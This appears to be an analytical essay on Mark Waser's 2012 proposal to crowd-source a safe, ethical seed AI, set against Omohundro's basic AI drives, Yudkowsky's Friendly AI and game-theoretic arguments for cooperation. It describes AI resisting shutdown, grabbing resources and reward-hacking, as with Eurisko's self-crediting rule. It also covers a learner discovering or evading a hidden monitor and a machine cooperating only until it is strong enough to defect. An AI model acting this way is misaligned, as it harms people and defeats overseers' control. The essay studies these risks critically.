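# Mark Waser's Proposal to Crowd-Source a Safe, Ethical Seed AI

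## What problem was Waser trying to solve?

Mark R. Waser's *Safely Crowd-Sourcing Critical Mass for a Self-improving Human-Level Learner/"Seed AI"* (2012) proposes that many people together build a small machine learner that could improve itself up to human level and would have morality in its design from the start. Waser is a software architect who writes on machine ethics. His paper appeared on pages 345 to 350 of *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2012*, the proceedings of a meeting in Palermo, edited by Chella, Pirrone and colleagues (2013). The researchers who met there model general-purpose intelligent machines on the human mind and brain.

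The proposal responds to four ideas that were already in circulation by 2012: seed AI, the "basic AI drives", Friendly AI and critical mass.

### Seed AI

A seed AI is a modest starting program designed to improve itself until it reaches human-level ability or beyond. According to LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, the term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013). In the strict sense given there, the program repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Each version builds the next, and the more capable a version is, the better it is at building its successor. The approach is attractive because the first version can be quite stupid, and getting a simple starting program right looks much easier than designing a whole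 mind.

The hope for self-improving AI is about as old as the field. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which listed self-improvement as a topic, and to Alan Turing's "child machine", which people would teach as they teach a human child until it reached adult intelligence. Hall also reports half a century of failed attempts and a dismissive label, the "bootstrap fallacy", for the belief that a system could keep learning and improving itself indefinitely.

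Self-improvement means a program can start out weak, but it also makes a mistake in the program's initial goal dangerous. The program can only use its current goal to judge whether a change to itself is an improvement. If its makers wrote that goal slightly wrong, the program will favour changes that serve the wrong goal better. It will also reject any change that would correct the goal, because a corrected successor would do worse by the current one. Later versions will be more capable but will still have the wrong goal.

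A program that starts with the right goal can also lose it when it rewrites itself. In a 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), AI researcher Steve Omohundro observed that a faster algorithm benefits a system for the rest of its existence, and that a change which subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, turns it into one that burns them.

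### The basic AI drives

A sufficiently capable system would therefore guard its goals. Omohundro thought almost any advanced AI would show this tendency and several others, whether its makers used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) calls them drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They are subgoals useful for nearly any final goal, so developers don't have to build them in.

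The talk illustrates them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more games. More computers, energy and matter would let it play more and better chess, so it tries to get them, and nothing in its goal takes into account the harm to whoever had them before. Better algorithms would permanently improve its chess, so it also tries to improve itself. To do that safely, it needs an accurate model of its own workings and an explicit statement of its goal, which it then protects. Omohundro concludes that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

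The robot's behaviour depends largely on how its makers phrase the goal. If the goal is to maximise an internal counter of games won, the easiest method is to increment the counter without playing chess, much as laboratory rats with wires in their pleasure centres pressed a lever and ignored food. A goal of winning actual games avoids this problem.

The example rests on a result from economics. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money at every step without ending up anywhere it likes better. The expected utility theorem shows, roughly, that an agent immune to this sort of loss must behave as if it had assigned a number to every outcome and always chose the action with the highest average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Markets and natural selection push living agents some way towards this, but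 they correct only the irrationalities that some rival currently exploits. A program that can inspect its own code could look for all of its irrationalities in advance. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will approach the economist's rational agent and will then keep their utility function (the table of numbers) as it is. He allows a few exceptions, the most interesting of which is an agent that deters its rivals by adding a goal of taking revenge, even when this harms the agent itself, and letting them see it.

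Omohundro thought that forbidding self-modification would not work. If changing itself serves the system's goal, the system will look for a way around any barrier. It can build a second program to do the forbidden computations, or run a modifiable layer on top of the code it is not allowed to change.

Omohundro derives these conclusions from a definition of an intelligent system as one that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so they hold for real machines to the extent that those machines fit the definition. The argument about resources is the simplest step. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that having more of them usually allows a better outcome. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, says Omohundro's most widely circulated claim is the warning that, unless they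 have explicit goals against it, AIs are "likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". The warning leaves room for designers to try to prevent this behaviour by giving AIs such goals.

### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky had been working on this since before Omohundro's paper. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a design document of nearly book length, Yudkowsky (2001) uses "Friendly AI" for systems that make real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans without harming them, however far the systems advance. The last condition rules out designs that are safe because the machine is not very clever or because it believes something false. Such designs may work well for a while and then "fail utterly in the long term". Yudkowsky also judged it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force, which leaves its goals as the way to make it safe.

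The 2001 architecture arranges goals in a hierarchy, with Friendliness alone at the top as the supergoal. Every other goal is a subgoal. The system pursues a subgoal only so far as it expects this to benefit the supergoal, and drops it when that expectation changes. The document illustrates this with an invented planet whose inhabitants fight political battles over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, but they disagree about which side produces fewer. A Friendly traffic controller would aim for fewer accidents, find out which side is safer, and send the cars there, without treating either party's rule as a value in itself.

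Under this arrangement, an AI with Omohundro's drives would value self-protection or extra computing power only where it helped people. The AI's tendency to preserve its goals, which was alarming in the chess robot, would now help the designer, provided the supergoal was right.

In 2001 Yudkowsky offered the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" as a summary for human readers, and said it was not a specification for a machine. He also set a demanding ideal, that a perfect Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was.

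Yudkowsky's 2004 answer was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with goals that sound harmless. An AI built around a reward button, which users press when the AI pleases them, may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored representations of reward. An AI trained to make humans smile may fill it with tiny smiley faces. In both cases, the AI could preserve its goal every time it rewrote itself, and the problem would be the goal.

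To do better, Yudkowsky separates what people decide from what they want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request but not help him. Yudkowsky would say Fred's *volition* is for box B. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up farther together.

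The condition "knew more" covers the diamond example, and "thought faster" covers a plan that a person would drop after another week's thought. The clause about the people we wish we were covers another version of Fred, who means to kill a man he hates but believes that hatred never justifies killing, and who would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of this Fred's volition. He includes "grown up farther together" because people form their views in company, so a model of each person thinking alone would be inaccurate.

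A strong and settled preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 per cent, so "coherent" does not mean a majority vote. Yudkowsky wanted it to be easier to block an action on the basis of the extrapolated wishes than to order one. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, he thought a young Friendly AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

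Yudkowsky gives several reasons for this roundabout procedure. One is to protect humans, their future and what is best in their nature, and he thought no short list of principles could do that. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, and a machine that had only ten of them would override the rest, for instance by keeping everyone from harm at the cost of their liberty. Another reason is to allow for moral growth. Segregated buses were within living memory in 2004, and some practice that now seems normal may look as bad to later generations, so a machine that made present-day morality permanent would also preserve its mistakes.

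He also worried that humanity might spend the rest of time regretting what a few programmers had chosen. CEV is therefore only a starting procedure. If humankind's extrapolated wishes were against running it, it would replace itself with something else or switch itself off. Finally, he argued that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a bigger vote than anybody else.

Yudkowsky wrote in the text that part of it had become obsolete within two days and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. He also thought that arguing over what a Friendly AI should want was easy and distracted from the hard technical problem of building a framework in which a goal could survive self-modification without wiping out the human species. Of these two texts, Waser's 2012 paper cites only the one from 2001. He discusses CEV in his 2014 paper.

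### Critical mass

Neither Omohundro nor Friendly AI specifies how much a builder should put into the seed. To answer that question, Waser turned to Alexei Samsonovich of George Mason University, the founder of the society behind the Palermo meeting. In their *Preface* to the papers of a 2008 symposium, Samsonovich and Mueller complain that engineers were automating human skills one at a time, at high cost, and getting machines that failed outside their narrow domain. They wanted "partners rather than tools", machines that set their own learning goals and need less human help as they grow. They describe the task as finding the "critical mass" of intelligence at which such growth sustains itself, then designing a series of increasingly advanced lessons for the machine.

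The metaphor comes from nuclear physics, and Samsonovich (2009) uses all of it, including the chain reaction, in *Why BICA is Necessary for AGI*. If a lump of uranium is too small, each splitting atom causes fewer than one other to split on average, and the reaction dies away, but in a large enough lump the reaction grows.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to learning. Suppose each thing a learner knows lets it pick up, on average, 0.9 further things. Its starting knowledge then limits how much it can ever know, however long it studies. If it starts with 100 items, its total will level off at 1,000, and if it starts with 200, at 2,000. If the average were 1.1 instead, there would be no limit.

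Waser's 2012 paper adopts the 2011 form of Samsonovich's hypothesis, which says that any learner that starts above a certain minimal set of cognitive and learning abilities will acquire the vital knowledge that a typical human would acquire in the same setting. The hypothesis also says that this minimum is the same for a wide range of learning environments, and that a learner that starts below it stays limited by its starting level.

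Two programs with almost equal abilities might work through the same school chemistry book, both able to read and store its sentences. The program just below the threshold cannot use a definition from chapter one to understand chapter two unless somebody supplies the connection. It finishes with a longer list of statements but is no better prepared for the next book. The program just above the threshold has one small extra ability. When it doesn't understand a word, it goes back, finds the definition and uses it to work out the sentence. What it learns in chapter one then helps it understand chapter two, and the chemistry book helps it understand the biology book. With the same books and teachers, it reaches the level of an ordinary student.

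Waser calls any learner above critical mass a seed AI. This differs somewhat from a program rewriting its own source code, since most of the growth comes from learning.

As evidence for such a threshold, Samsonovich and Mueller could point to only one system known to grow in this way, the human brain. How to define the threshold was an open question for a discussion panel at their 2008 symposium. A year later, Samsonovich argued that researchers could identify it by experiment. The call for papers that Williams (2012) circulated for the Palermo meeting, *CFP BICA 2012*, still listed the critical mass of a human-level learner among its topics. Waser was building on a conjecture, which he himself called a hypothesis.

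### What Waser thought had gone wrong

Waser's paper opens by noting that AI had yet to produce even a simple "Advice Taker", a program with common sense that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had described in the late 1950s. He blamed this mainly on what researchers had chosen to work on. They were building problem-solvers or analysing intelligence rigorously, and hardly anyone was trying to create a self that could learn to be intelligent. By a self, Waser meant an agent with its own intentions, as opposed to a tool that solves the problems other people set it. Unlike a passive oracle that answers questions, the machine he had in mind would explore, experiment and invent in pursuit of specific goals. He argued that nothing can improve itself without having a self. The 2014 paper adds that a machine whose purposes all come from its makers becomes brittle as soon as it meets something unexpected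 outside the closed world they specified.

His other complaint was about safety. The best-known plan for a safe self-improving machine made everything depend on a single supergoal. Waser, citing Yudkowsky's 2001 document, called this a "single-point-of-failure top-down-only approach". He wanted a crowd to build the machine and its morality to be anchored at many points.

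## What did the 2012 paper propose, and what was built afterwards?

Most of Waser's six-page paper, in the volume edited by Chella and colleagues, describes the machine, and one paragraph at the end covers the crowd that would build it. Waser wants to create a safe learner rather than intelligence, "whatever that is". He defines a learner as a system that fits each new piece of knowledge into its model of the world and its skills well enough to use it at once and build on it later. A learner can pick up skills such as memorising facts, making discoveries and running algorithms, but a system that can do only those things doesn't count as a learner.

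### Why a self comes before intelligence

In 2012 Waser defended this order with little more than the remark that self-improvement needs a self. That remark alone proves little. A compiler, which translates source code into something a computer can run, can become faster by translating an improved version of its own source code, and nobody would say it has intentions.

Waser gave a fuller argument in 2014, drawing on the frame problem, the puzzle of how an agent in an open-ended world works out which facts matter to what it is doing. A robot fetching a cup of tea should ignore the wallpaper and notice a crack in the cup. The crack matters because the robot is supposed to deliver the tea, but a list of facts about the kitchen wouldn't mark it as important. Waser connects this with David Hume's point that facts alone never settle what ought to be done, and he thinks an intention fills the gap.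 He also quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, who compared computers to books and smoke signals, whose symbols mean only what people take them to mean. Waser blames the brittleness of present machines on their purposes being borrowed from people, and concludes that an AI needs intentions of its own.

The last step is doubtful. The robot can judge the crack by a purpose its owner gave it, if it knows enough about cups. Large language models take their tasks from users and handle many situations that no programmer listed, and their makers did not begin by designing a self. Waser could answer that training has given these models some purposes of their own. But those purposes would have come from the same training as the intelligence, whereas he thought builders had to supply the purposes first.

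### What the learner contains

In Waser's design, the self consists of the hardware, the memory and the processes currently running. The learner starts with a competent model of each and sensors that detect changes in them. Its working goal is to acquire and integrate knowledge. Because of the dangers Omohundro had described, Waser puts the moral restriction "Do not defect from the community" above that goal.

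Waser also wanted the learner to be able to predict its own future states fairly exactly, which was a departure from the human model. People deceive themselves, which helps them deceive others. They often can't retrieve the reasons for their own moral judgements. They even have to infer that they have performed an action, and sometimes they believe they did when they didn't. Waser called these "bugs" and wanted none of them in the learner.

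Waser divides the software into an operating system, many "subconscious" and tool processes, and a single conscious learning process. The conscious process can create or change many of the tools, but it cannot access the operating system. For the operating system, he suggested existing robotics software, either the open-source Robot Operating System or a free Microsoft package. The operating system allocates memory and processor time. It also acts as a security monitor that can report problems without the conscious process being aware of it. If the conscious process becomes worrying, the operating system can cut its processor time and memory.

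Hidden monitoring is hard to reconcile with the demand for self-knowledge. A learner that accurately models its own running processes has a good chance of discovering the monitor, and if a learner can't discover it, its self-model is incomplete.

The conscious process deals with the world only through a subconscious model, which provides information about what is happening and predicts what should happen next. The model sends an "anomaly interrupt" when events don't match the prediction. Waser hoped this would reduce brittleness, since the learner would detect when its knowledge had stopped working. Subconscious processes also generate emotions, which use the same channel and affect which information reaches the conscious process and how urgent it appears.

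Suppose the learner is playing a trading game and has promised another player some timber. Its conscious process begins a plan to take the payment and keep the timber. The subconscious processes detect that this violates the rules of cooperation and flood the conscious process with urgent interrupts until it drops the plan or escalates the problem to someone else.

For this to work, the learner needs some fixed idea of what counts as a violation. Waser therefore puts "relatively immutable" concepts into the starting world model and attaches the emotions to them, much as evolution has primed people to react to snakes. He expects many such anchors to keep the machine's morality stable even if one fails, but this works only if they fail independently. If the learner came to understand "community" in a way that left out most people, every anchor that depended on that concept would shift at once.

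Waser recommends building the conscious process as a blackboard system, a shared workspace where specialised programs post partial results for others to use. He draws on Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which consciousness works roughly like a stage, making selected information available to many unconscious processes. He bases the conscious process's job of producing one coherent plan for the whole self on John Carver's scheme for governing boards.

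The 2012 paper doesn't explain how the learner integrates knowledge, the ability that separates a learner above critical mass from one below it. Waser points to existing programs, including Douglas Hofstadter's Copycat, which solves puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" He deliberately left the structure open to restrict developers no more than safety required. That is a reasonable way to invite contributions, but it leaves the hardest part of the problem to the crowd.

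### Emotions the learner cannot edit

In the 2012 design, emotions come from subconscious processes, many of which the conscious process can alter. Waser locks the operating system and adds "multiple redundant logical, emotional and moral reasons" for the learner not to try to change it, but he doesn't list which other processes are off limits. He closed this gap in 2014 by requiring moral emotions that the machine can't change any more than people can change theirs.

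Waser's reasoning starts from human weakness. People are prone to greed and addiction, and guilt and shame, which they can't switch off, usually save them. They can also use clever reasoning to justify harming others for their own gain. Waser therefore wanted well-designed emotions that could overrule calculation. An agent that could delete its guilt would have the most reason to do so when the guilt was holding it back.

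His evidence from computing is Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented new rules of thumb and scored each for its worth. In Lenat's 1983 account, which Waser quotes, one of the first rules Eurisko produced quickly reached a score close to the maximum of 999, and at first Lenat could not understand why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. Such cheating was hard to stop because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards placed there. Lenat finally set aside a small body of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

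In another episode, Eurisko produced a rule that all machine-made rules were bad and should be removed. That rule was itself machine-made, and by luck it was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

Eurisko is good evidence for locking the code that keeps a program's score so that the program can't change it. Waser goes further and concludes that systems able to modify themselves completely are "unavoidably problematical". But Eurisko is a single program, and its protected code only had to withstand rules that found loopholes by chance. A more capable learner could search for them. Omohundro's objection to banning self-modification also applies here, because a conscious process that can create new tools could create one to do the forbidden thinking, or to filter out the urgent messages before acting on them. Waser's defence is that the learner would not want to do this. But that reluctance comes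 largely from the same emotions that the lock protects, so a failure of either the lock or the emotions weakens the other.

The two papers are also in some tension. In 2012 Waser considered it a human defect that moral feeling is almost cut off from conscious reasoning, but in 2014 he wanted feelings that reasoning could not alter. A learner that sees exactly why it feels guilty but can't change the feeling could meet both demands. Waser doesn't work out such a design in either paper.

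### Who the crowd is and who checks its work

In the 2012 proposal, anyone could download a simple base agent and give it more complex behaviour, through a drag-and-drop interface or by ordinary programming. The agents would compete in games or do useful work. Waser complained that AI researchers wasted much of their effort rebuilding things that already existed on another platform. He wanted critical mass to consist of ready-made components whose abilities and commands the learner understands. To attract contributors, he proposed "gamification", the use of game features such as points and competition, and cited the game designer Jane McGonigal. He expected the effort to improve the world's common knowledge and humanity's "moral cohesiveness" even if it produced no learner.

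Crowd-sourcing also fits Waser's picture of the mind. He cites Marvin Minsky's description of a mind as a society of simple agents and Eric Baum's description of it as an economy of "idiots". He sees the same pattern in groups of people, citing Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for argument, so that biased individuals can reach good conclusions together. He even says that the United States is conscious because it integrates information. The comparison gives some reason to expect good work from people who argue with one another, but they also need a way to settle what they accept, and Waser doesn't describe one.

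Waser also doesn't explain how anyone would check the contributions. Programmers may customise the agents in almost any "safe" manner, but he puts "safe" in quotation marks and doesn't define it. The abstract calls the whole process "sousveillance", which means watching from below, as when members of the public film the police. The body of the paper doesn't use the term, so it could mean that contributors watch one another or that the public watches the builders. The only provision against bad contributors is a remark in parentheses that the operating system may include protection against "hostile humans, inept builders, and the learner itself".

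Open development has advantages for a project like this because many reviewers can find errors that a small team misses, and outsiders can object to a moral rule while it is still easy to change. In the same year, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, drawing on the open-source project OpenCog, took a middle position. They doubted that any method could guarantee a friendly machine, and looked for ways to improve the odds, such as keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

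A malicious contributor could still submit a component with a hidden fault. Points would also tempt people to collect credit without adding anything, as Eurisko's rule did. Open-source software projects deal with much of this by having trusted maintainers test and approve each change, and Waser's project could have done the same.

Copying is a harder problem. Anyone who downloads the base agent has its monitor, locked operating system and moral anchors on their own computer and can remove them. Waser's lock is designed to stop the learner and does little against the machine's owner. The critical-mass hypothesis makes the problem worse. Its minimum is a set of cognitive and learning abilities, so a copy without moral emotions would still be above the threshold and should learn as well as the original. Something similar has happened with language models whose developers publish the weights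 (the numbers learned in training), since users can cheaply retrain these models to stop refusing harmful requests.

Defenders of openness can reply that thieves can copy a closed project too, and that a stripped copy would face many well-behaved agents. Waser believed that many diverse agents do better than one immense agent, and that sociability therefore wins "eventually". But an open seed would let anybody make a badly designed machine, which he conceded could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem.

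### From the plan to working systems

Waser's next papers focused more on the self than on crowd-sourcing. In *Safe/Moral Autopoiesis and Consciousness*, from 2013, he set out to design "a self-understanding, self-improving loop" that would be the entire seed AI. Autopoiesis is a biological term for a system continually producing and maintaining itself. He started from Richard Dawkins's speculation that consciousness may arise when the brain's simulation of the world becomes so complete that it has to include a model of itself, and worked out the consequences from a set of axioms. The 2014 paper mentions the earlier plan to build a learner above critical mass but doesn't return to the download-and-play scheme. It adds a way of scoring actions morally and says that much work remains.

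In 2016, Waser and David Kelley described something closer to a working system, the Independent Core Observer Model, an architecture in which emotions are central. It had two emotional states, each with eight values, and a hierarchy of needs. In one test, the system came to "enjoy" painful input after a period of isolation. The report left out important parts of the design and the numbers behind the result, so readers can't judge how large the change was or whether it was just a by-product of how the program updated its sixteen values.

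If the result is sound, it poses a problem for Waser's theory of safety. He wanted to prevent the machine from editing its own moral emotions, but in this test the system's response to pain changed through experience, without the system rewriting its code. A machine that can't delete its guilt might still learn to feel guilty about the wrong things, or stop feeling guilty, after an unusual enough history.

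In 2019 Waser returned, at least in name, to the idea of using a crowd. *A Collective Intelligence Research Platform for Cultivating Benevolent "Seed" Artificial Intelligences* (Waser, 2019), written for a Stanford symposium on conscious AI, combined group intelligence with the seed AI. The computer-science bibliography dblp also lists a paper for the same symposium by Kelley and Mathew Twymon on the Independent Core Observer Model and ways of measuring its consciousness.

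Kelley later built human-mediated systems, in which people supply some of the judgement while the system runs. Like Waser's plan, they combine a group of people with an emotional architecture, but they don't test that plan, because a test of critical mass needs a learner that does its own thinking. When people supply some of the judgement, a good answer may come from them, and improvement over time may show only that they have become better at working with the system.

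### Self-improvement in 2026

Meanwhile, self-improvement has become a practical aim for companies with far larger resources. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good's 1965 prediction of an "intelligence explosion", which remained theoretical for more than half a century. Now at least one startup advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and the leading companies have similar ideas. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

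While Waser looked for the smallest set of abilities from which a learner could grow, these companies begin with very large models trained on more text than any person could read. The models then help to produce their successors, for instance by generating training examples, grading answers and writing research code. Their success shows that machines can acquire a great deal of human knowledge, but it is little evidence about critical mass, because models that begin with so much can't show how little would have been enough.

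*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), a position paper with ties to Meta's research laboratory FAIR, recommends that humans and AI improve together. It argues that autonomous self-improvement is neither the fastest nor the safest route to superintelligence. Waser had a similar hope for the crowd, but he wanted anyone with a computer to be able to take part, and few organisations can afford the computing power needed to train a leading model.

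His protected emotions have no obvious place in such a model. Training spreads whatever values the model has across billions of weights, and further training can change them, so engineers can't simply isolate the moral part and lock it. They can lock things outside the model, namely the code that scores its answers during training and the tests and monitors they use to check it. This is much like Lenat's remedy for Eurisko, and it stops working if the company lets the model rewrite the scoring code and the tests.

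## Why did Waser expect cooperative ethics to keep it safe, and does the argument hold?

Waser expected a far-sighted machine to treat others well because doing so would get it more of what it wanted. This argument is good for agents that need one another but much weaker for an agent powerful enough to manage alone, which is the case that worries people most. Waser eventually added a rule to stop any agent from becoming that powerful.

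### From a universal ethics to Haidt's definition

The 2012 restriction "Do not defect from the community" followed several years of work on ethics. Waser (2008), in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, began with the observation that people seem to have several moral systems, which conflict on all but the simplest questions. Waser thought that ethics had a universal foundation, though most people conclude from these conflicts that it has no simple one. In his view, each system was only partly evolved, and people had generalised each one wrongly. He described the universal foundation as an attractor for intelligent behaviour.

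An attractor is a state that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. If ethics is an attractor, intelligent agents with very different origins should drift towards it, and a designer only has to start the machine somewhere that leads there. The claim is weaker if there are other attractors, because an agent could settle into one of those instead.

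In 2009 Waser followed this with a paper on a "safe ethical system" for intelligent machines. He also condensed his ethics into three rules in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a LessWrong post in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Under these rules, an agent should not be selfish, should not be "short-sighted or over-optimize", and should maximise the fulfilment of "all conscious and willed goals". It should give equal importance to the number and diversity of those goals, and weigh its own goals equally with everyone else's.

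Readers found the rules too vague to program. One pointed out that "selfish" makes sense for people, who start out self-centred, but not obviously for a machine. An AI might want nothing for itself and still make its creator happy by leaving everybody else worse off. Waser defended the rule against over-optimising by pointing to experience with simulations, which can run normally until some missing detail sends them to an absurd extreme. He also cited a person who sacrifices happiness to pursue money. A reader replied that this person has the wrong goal, and that a machine following Waser's advice would throw away some of its money. When somebody suggested just telling the machine to optimise its top-level goal, Waser called this clear and helpful.

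The argument therefore depends mostly on the rule about fulfilling everyone's goals, which has its own problems. If one neighbour wants a quiet street and another wants a nightclub, the rule gives no way to compare their goals. A machine could also raise the number of goals fulfilled by creating millions of minds with varied goals that are easy to satisfy.

By 2014 Waser had adopted the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality, whose function is to "suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". This standard is less demanding than the three goals, since agents can live together without maximising anything. But Haidt was describing what moral systems do for human groups, and a band of robbers can effectively suppress selfishness among its own members. A designer still has to decide who belongs to the community, and Waser included every intelligent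 self, biological or not.

### Scoring an action

Waser wanted a machine to be able to calculate with this definition. In 2011 he had tried to put numbers on living well, using seven subgoals much like Omohundro's drives:

- self-improvement
- rationality and integrity
- preventing fraud and "counterfeit utility"
- survival and self-protection
- efficiency in getting and using resources
- community
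- reproduction

Counterfeit utility presumably means reward without the achievement, as when the chess robot increments its counter of games won. In 2014 Waser proposed to score the morality of an action by its effect on these subgoals for other individuals, so an agent gets no moral credit for helping itself.

In an invented example, a machine that keeps the stock records for three traders sharing a warehouse discovers that one of them has been inflating his figures, and it considers telling the other two. Suppose that telling them would change the traders' combined position by +6 on preventing fraud, +2 on efficiency and −5 on community, because the three would stop trusting one another, and would leave the other four subgoals unchanged. With equal weights, the score is 6 + 2 − 5 = +3, so the machine should tell them. If community counts double, the score is 6 + 2 − 10 = −2, so it should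 keep quiet. Waser supplies no weights, so his scheme supports either verdict.

Waser doesn't explain how to combine the effects on different people either. If nearly all the loss falls on the cheat, a rule that protects the worst-off person might forbid an action that a simple sum allows. He hoped to quantify justice and diversity later.

Waser thought one advantage of the scheme was that it could model the very different moralities of political groups. It probably can, if each group gets its own weights. But a scheme flexible enough to fit every group's morality can't determine which of them a machine should follow.

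A more promising idea was to average the effects of one type of action, such as breaking a promise, over many cases. Waser believed that consequences ultimately decide what is right, but that agents often have to follow rules because nobody can predict consequences reliably. The averages would supply those rules, but they would still depend on the missing weights.

### Why an agent would cooperate

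None of this gives a powerful machine a reason to care about its moral score. Waser offered a reason in 2008, when he cited human beings as proof that intelligent agents need not behave like sociopaths. He argued that any agent with enough foresight will realise that ignoring other people's interests works only for a short time before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". In the LessWrong post's gentler version, an agent begins with "I want what I want", notices that the community can punish it merely by withholding help, and decides to be ethical to get assistance and avoid interference.

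In 2011 Waser added the value of a good reputation to his argument, in a three-page paper called *Wisdom Does Imply Benevolence*. The paper appeared in IACAP's *The Computational Turn*, the proceedings of a conference on computing and philosophy. If an agent is known to have been trustworthy when nobody forced it to be, others can use fewer resources to defend themselves against it and share some of what they save with it.

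The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a way to check this reasoning. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

Over many rounds, the answer depends on how much a player cares about the future. Let a point in the next round be worth *w* points now, a point in the round after that *w*², and so on, with *w* between 0 and 1. Suppose also that one defection ends cooperation for good. The two options are then worth:

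- cooperating throughout: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
- defecting now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when *w* is 0.5 or more. At *w* = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting is worth 14. So Waser is right about players like these, and right that the better choice depends on foresight.

He recommended a milder punishment than this, "optimistic tit-for-tat". In ordinary tit-for-tat, a player copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. A player who cheats once and then makes amends gets 5 and then 0 instead of two 3s, which leaves them worse off only if *w* is above about 0.67. Forgiveness repairs accidental quarrels, but it also reduces the penalty for cheating.

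The players also must not know which round is the last. If they do, they have nothing to lose by defecting in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Waser used this problem to argue against machines with a single final goal. Like a player in the last round, such a machine would let nothing get in its way once it was close to its goal. He preferred agents with open-ended goals because they would avoid alienating anyone they might need later.

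Waser's talk of attractors also has a problem, because mutual defection is stable too. The best reply to a player who always defects is to defect every time, so even far-sighted players can get stuck defecting.

### When nobody can retaliate

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might make a machine kinder. The machine might find kindness useful, develop a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged these routes insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately designed for them. Waser reports that they objected to the pitchforks argument because an AI might be so powerful that "puny humans can't threaten it".

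Suppose one number in the game changes, so that after the break the stronger player can take what it needs and earns 4 points a round instead of 1. Defecting is then worth 5 + 4*w*/(1 − *w*), which is more than the 3/(1 − *w*) from cooperating for every possible *w*. More foresight widens defecting's lead, from 9 points against 6 at *w* = 0.5 to 41 against 30 at *w* = 0.9.

An agent earns 3 a round from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to cooperate if it would earn at least that much after a break. If it would earn only 2, it can still have reason to cooperate, provided it is patient enough. Waser's argument therefore holds only if every agent remains worse off without the others than with them, and this can change as a machine improves itself. A weak machine that expects to become strong should cooperate until it is strong, so its good record may be little evidence of how it will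 behave later.

Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, describes a talk in which Fox used horses to make the same point. Self-interested kindness depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward, and horses can do little of this to people. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. That is a fair point about people, but the movement's members care about animals for the animals' own sake, not because animals can punish or reward them. Whether a machine would care about others in this way is still in dispute.

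Waser replied in 2011 that Fox and Shulman had underestimated how much an agent loses by not cooperating. He compared a machine that destroyed humanity to people destroying the rainforests, trading enormous knowledge and future possibilities for convenience. The comparison weakens his argument, because people have kept cutting down the rainforests. He also expected "more powerful benevolent entities" to make the destroyer pay reparations. Such entities would certainly help if they existed, but the first machine to surpass everyone on Earth would have none nearby.

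Two concessions in the same paper damage the argument. Waser calls benevolence a drive only where it does not directly conflict with an agent's goals, and the chess robot's need for computers and energy conflicts with everybody else's use of them. He also allows that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfectly calculating agent, would exploit the advantages of cooperation even if its eventual goals were malevolent. Such an agent would cooperate until it was ready to act on those goals.

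By 2014 Waser had an answer that did not depend on threats. He argued that sociability wins in the end because diverse minds do better than one immense mind, citing Scott Page's book on the benefits of diversity. But a powerful machine could get its diversity from other machines, or by running many different programs itself, and not need people. Waser also conceded that sociopathy could last long enough to be a problem, and humanity might not survive until it ends.

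### Whether a wiser machine would choose better goals

Like Fox and Shulman, Waser did not think intelligence alone would make a machine safe. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, so giving more of it to a machine with an evil goal only makes the machine more dangerous. He hoped wisdom would make it safe, and he defined wisdom as actually choosing to fulfil as many goals as possible. To illustrate the difference, he noted that many highly intelligent people smoke although they know it will harm them.

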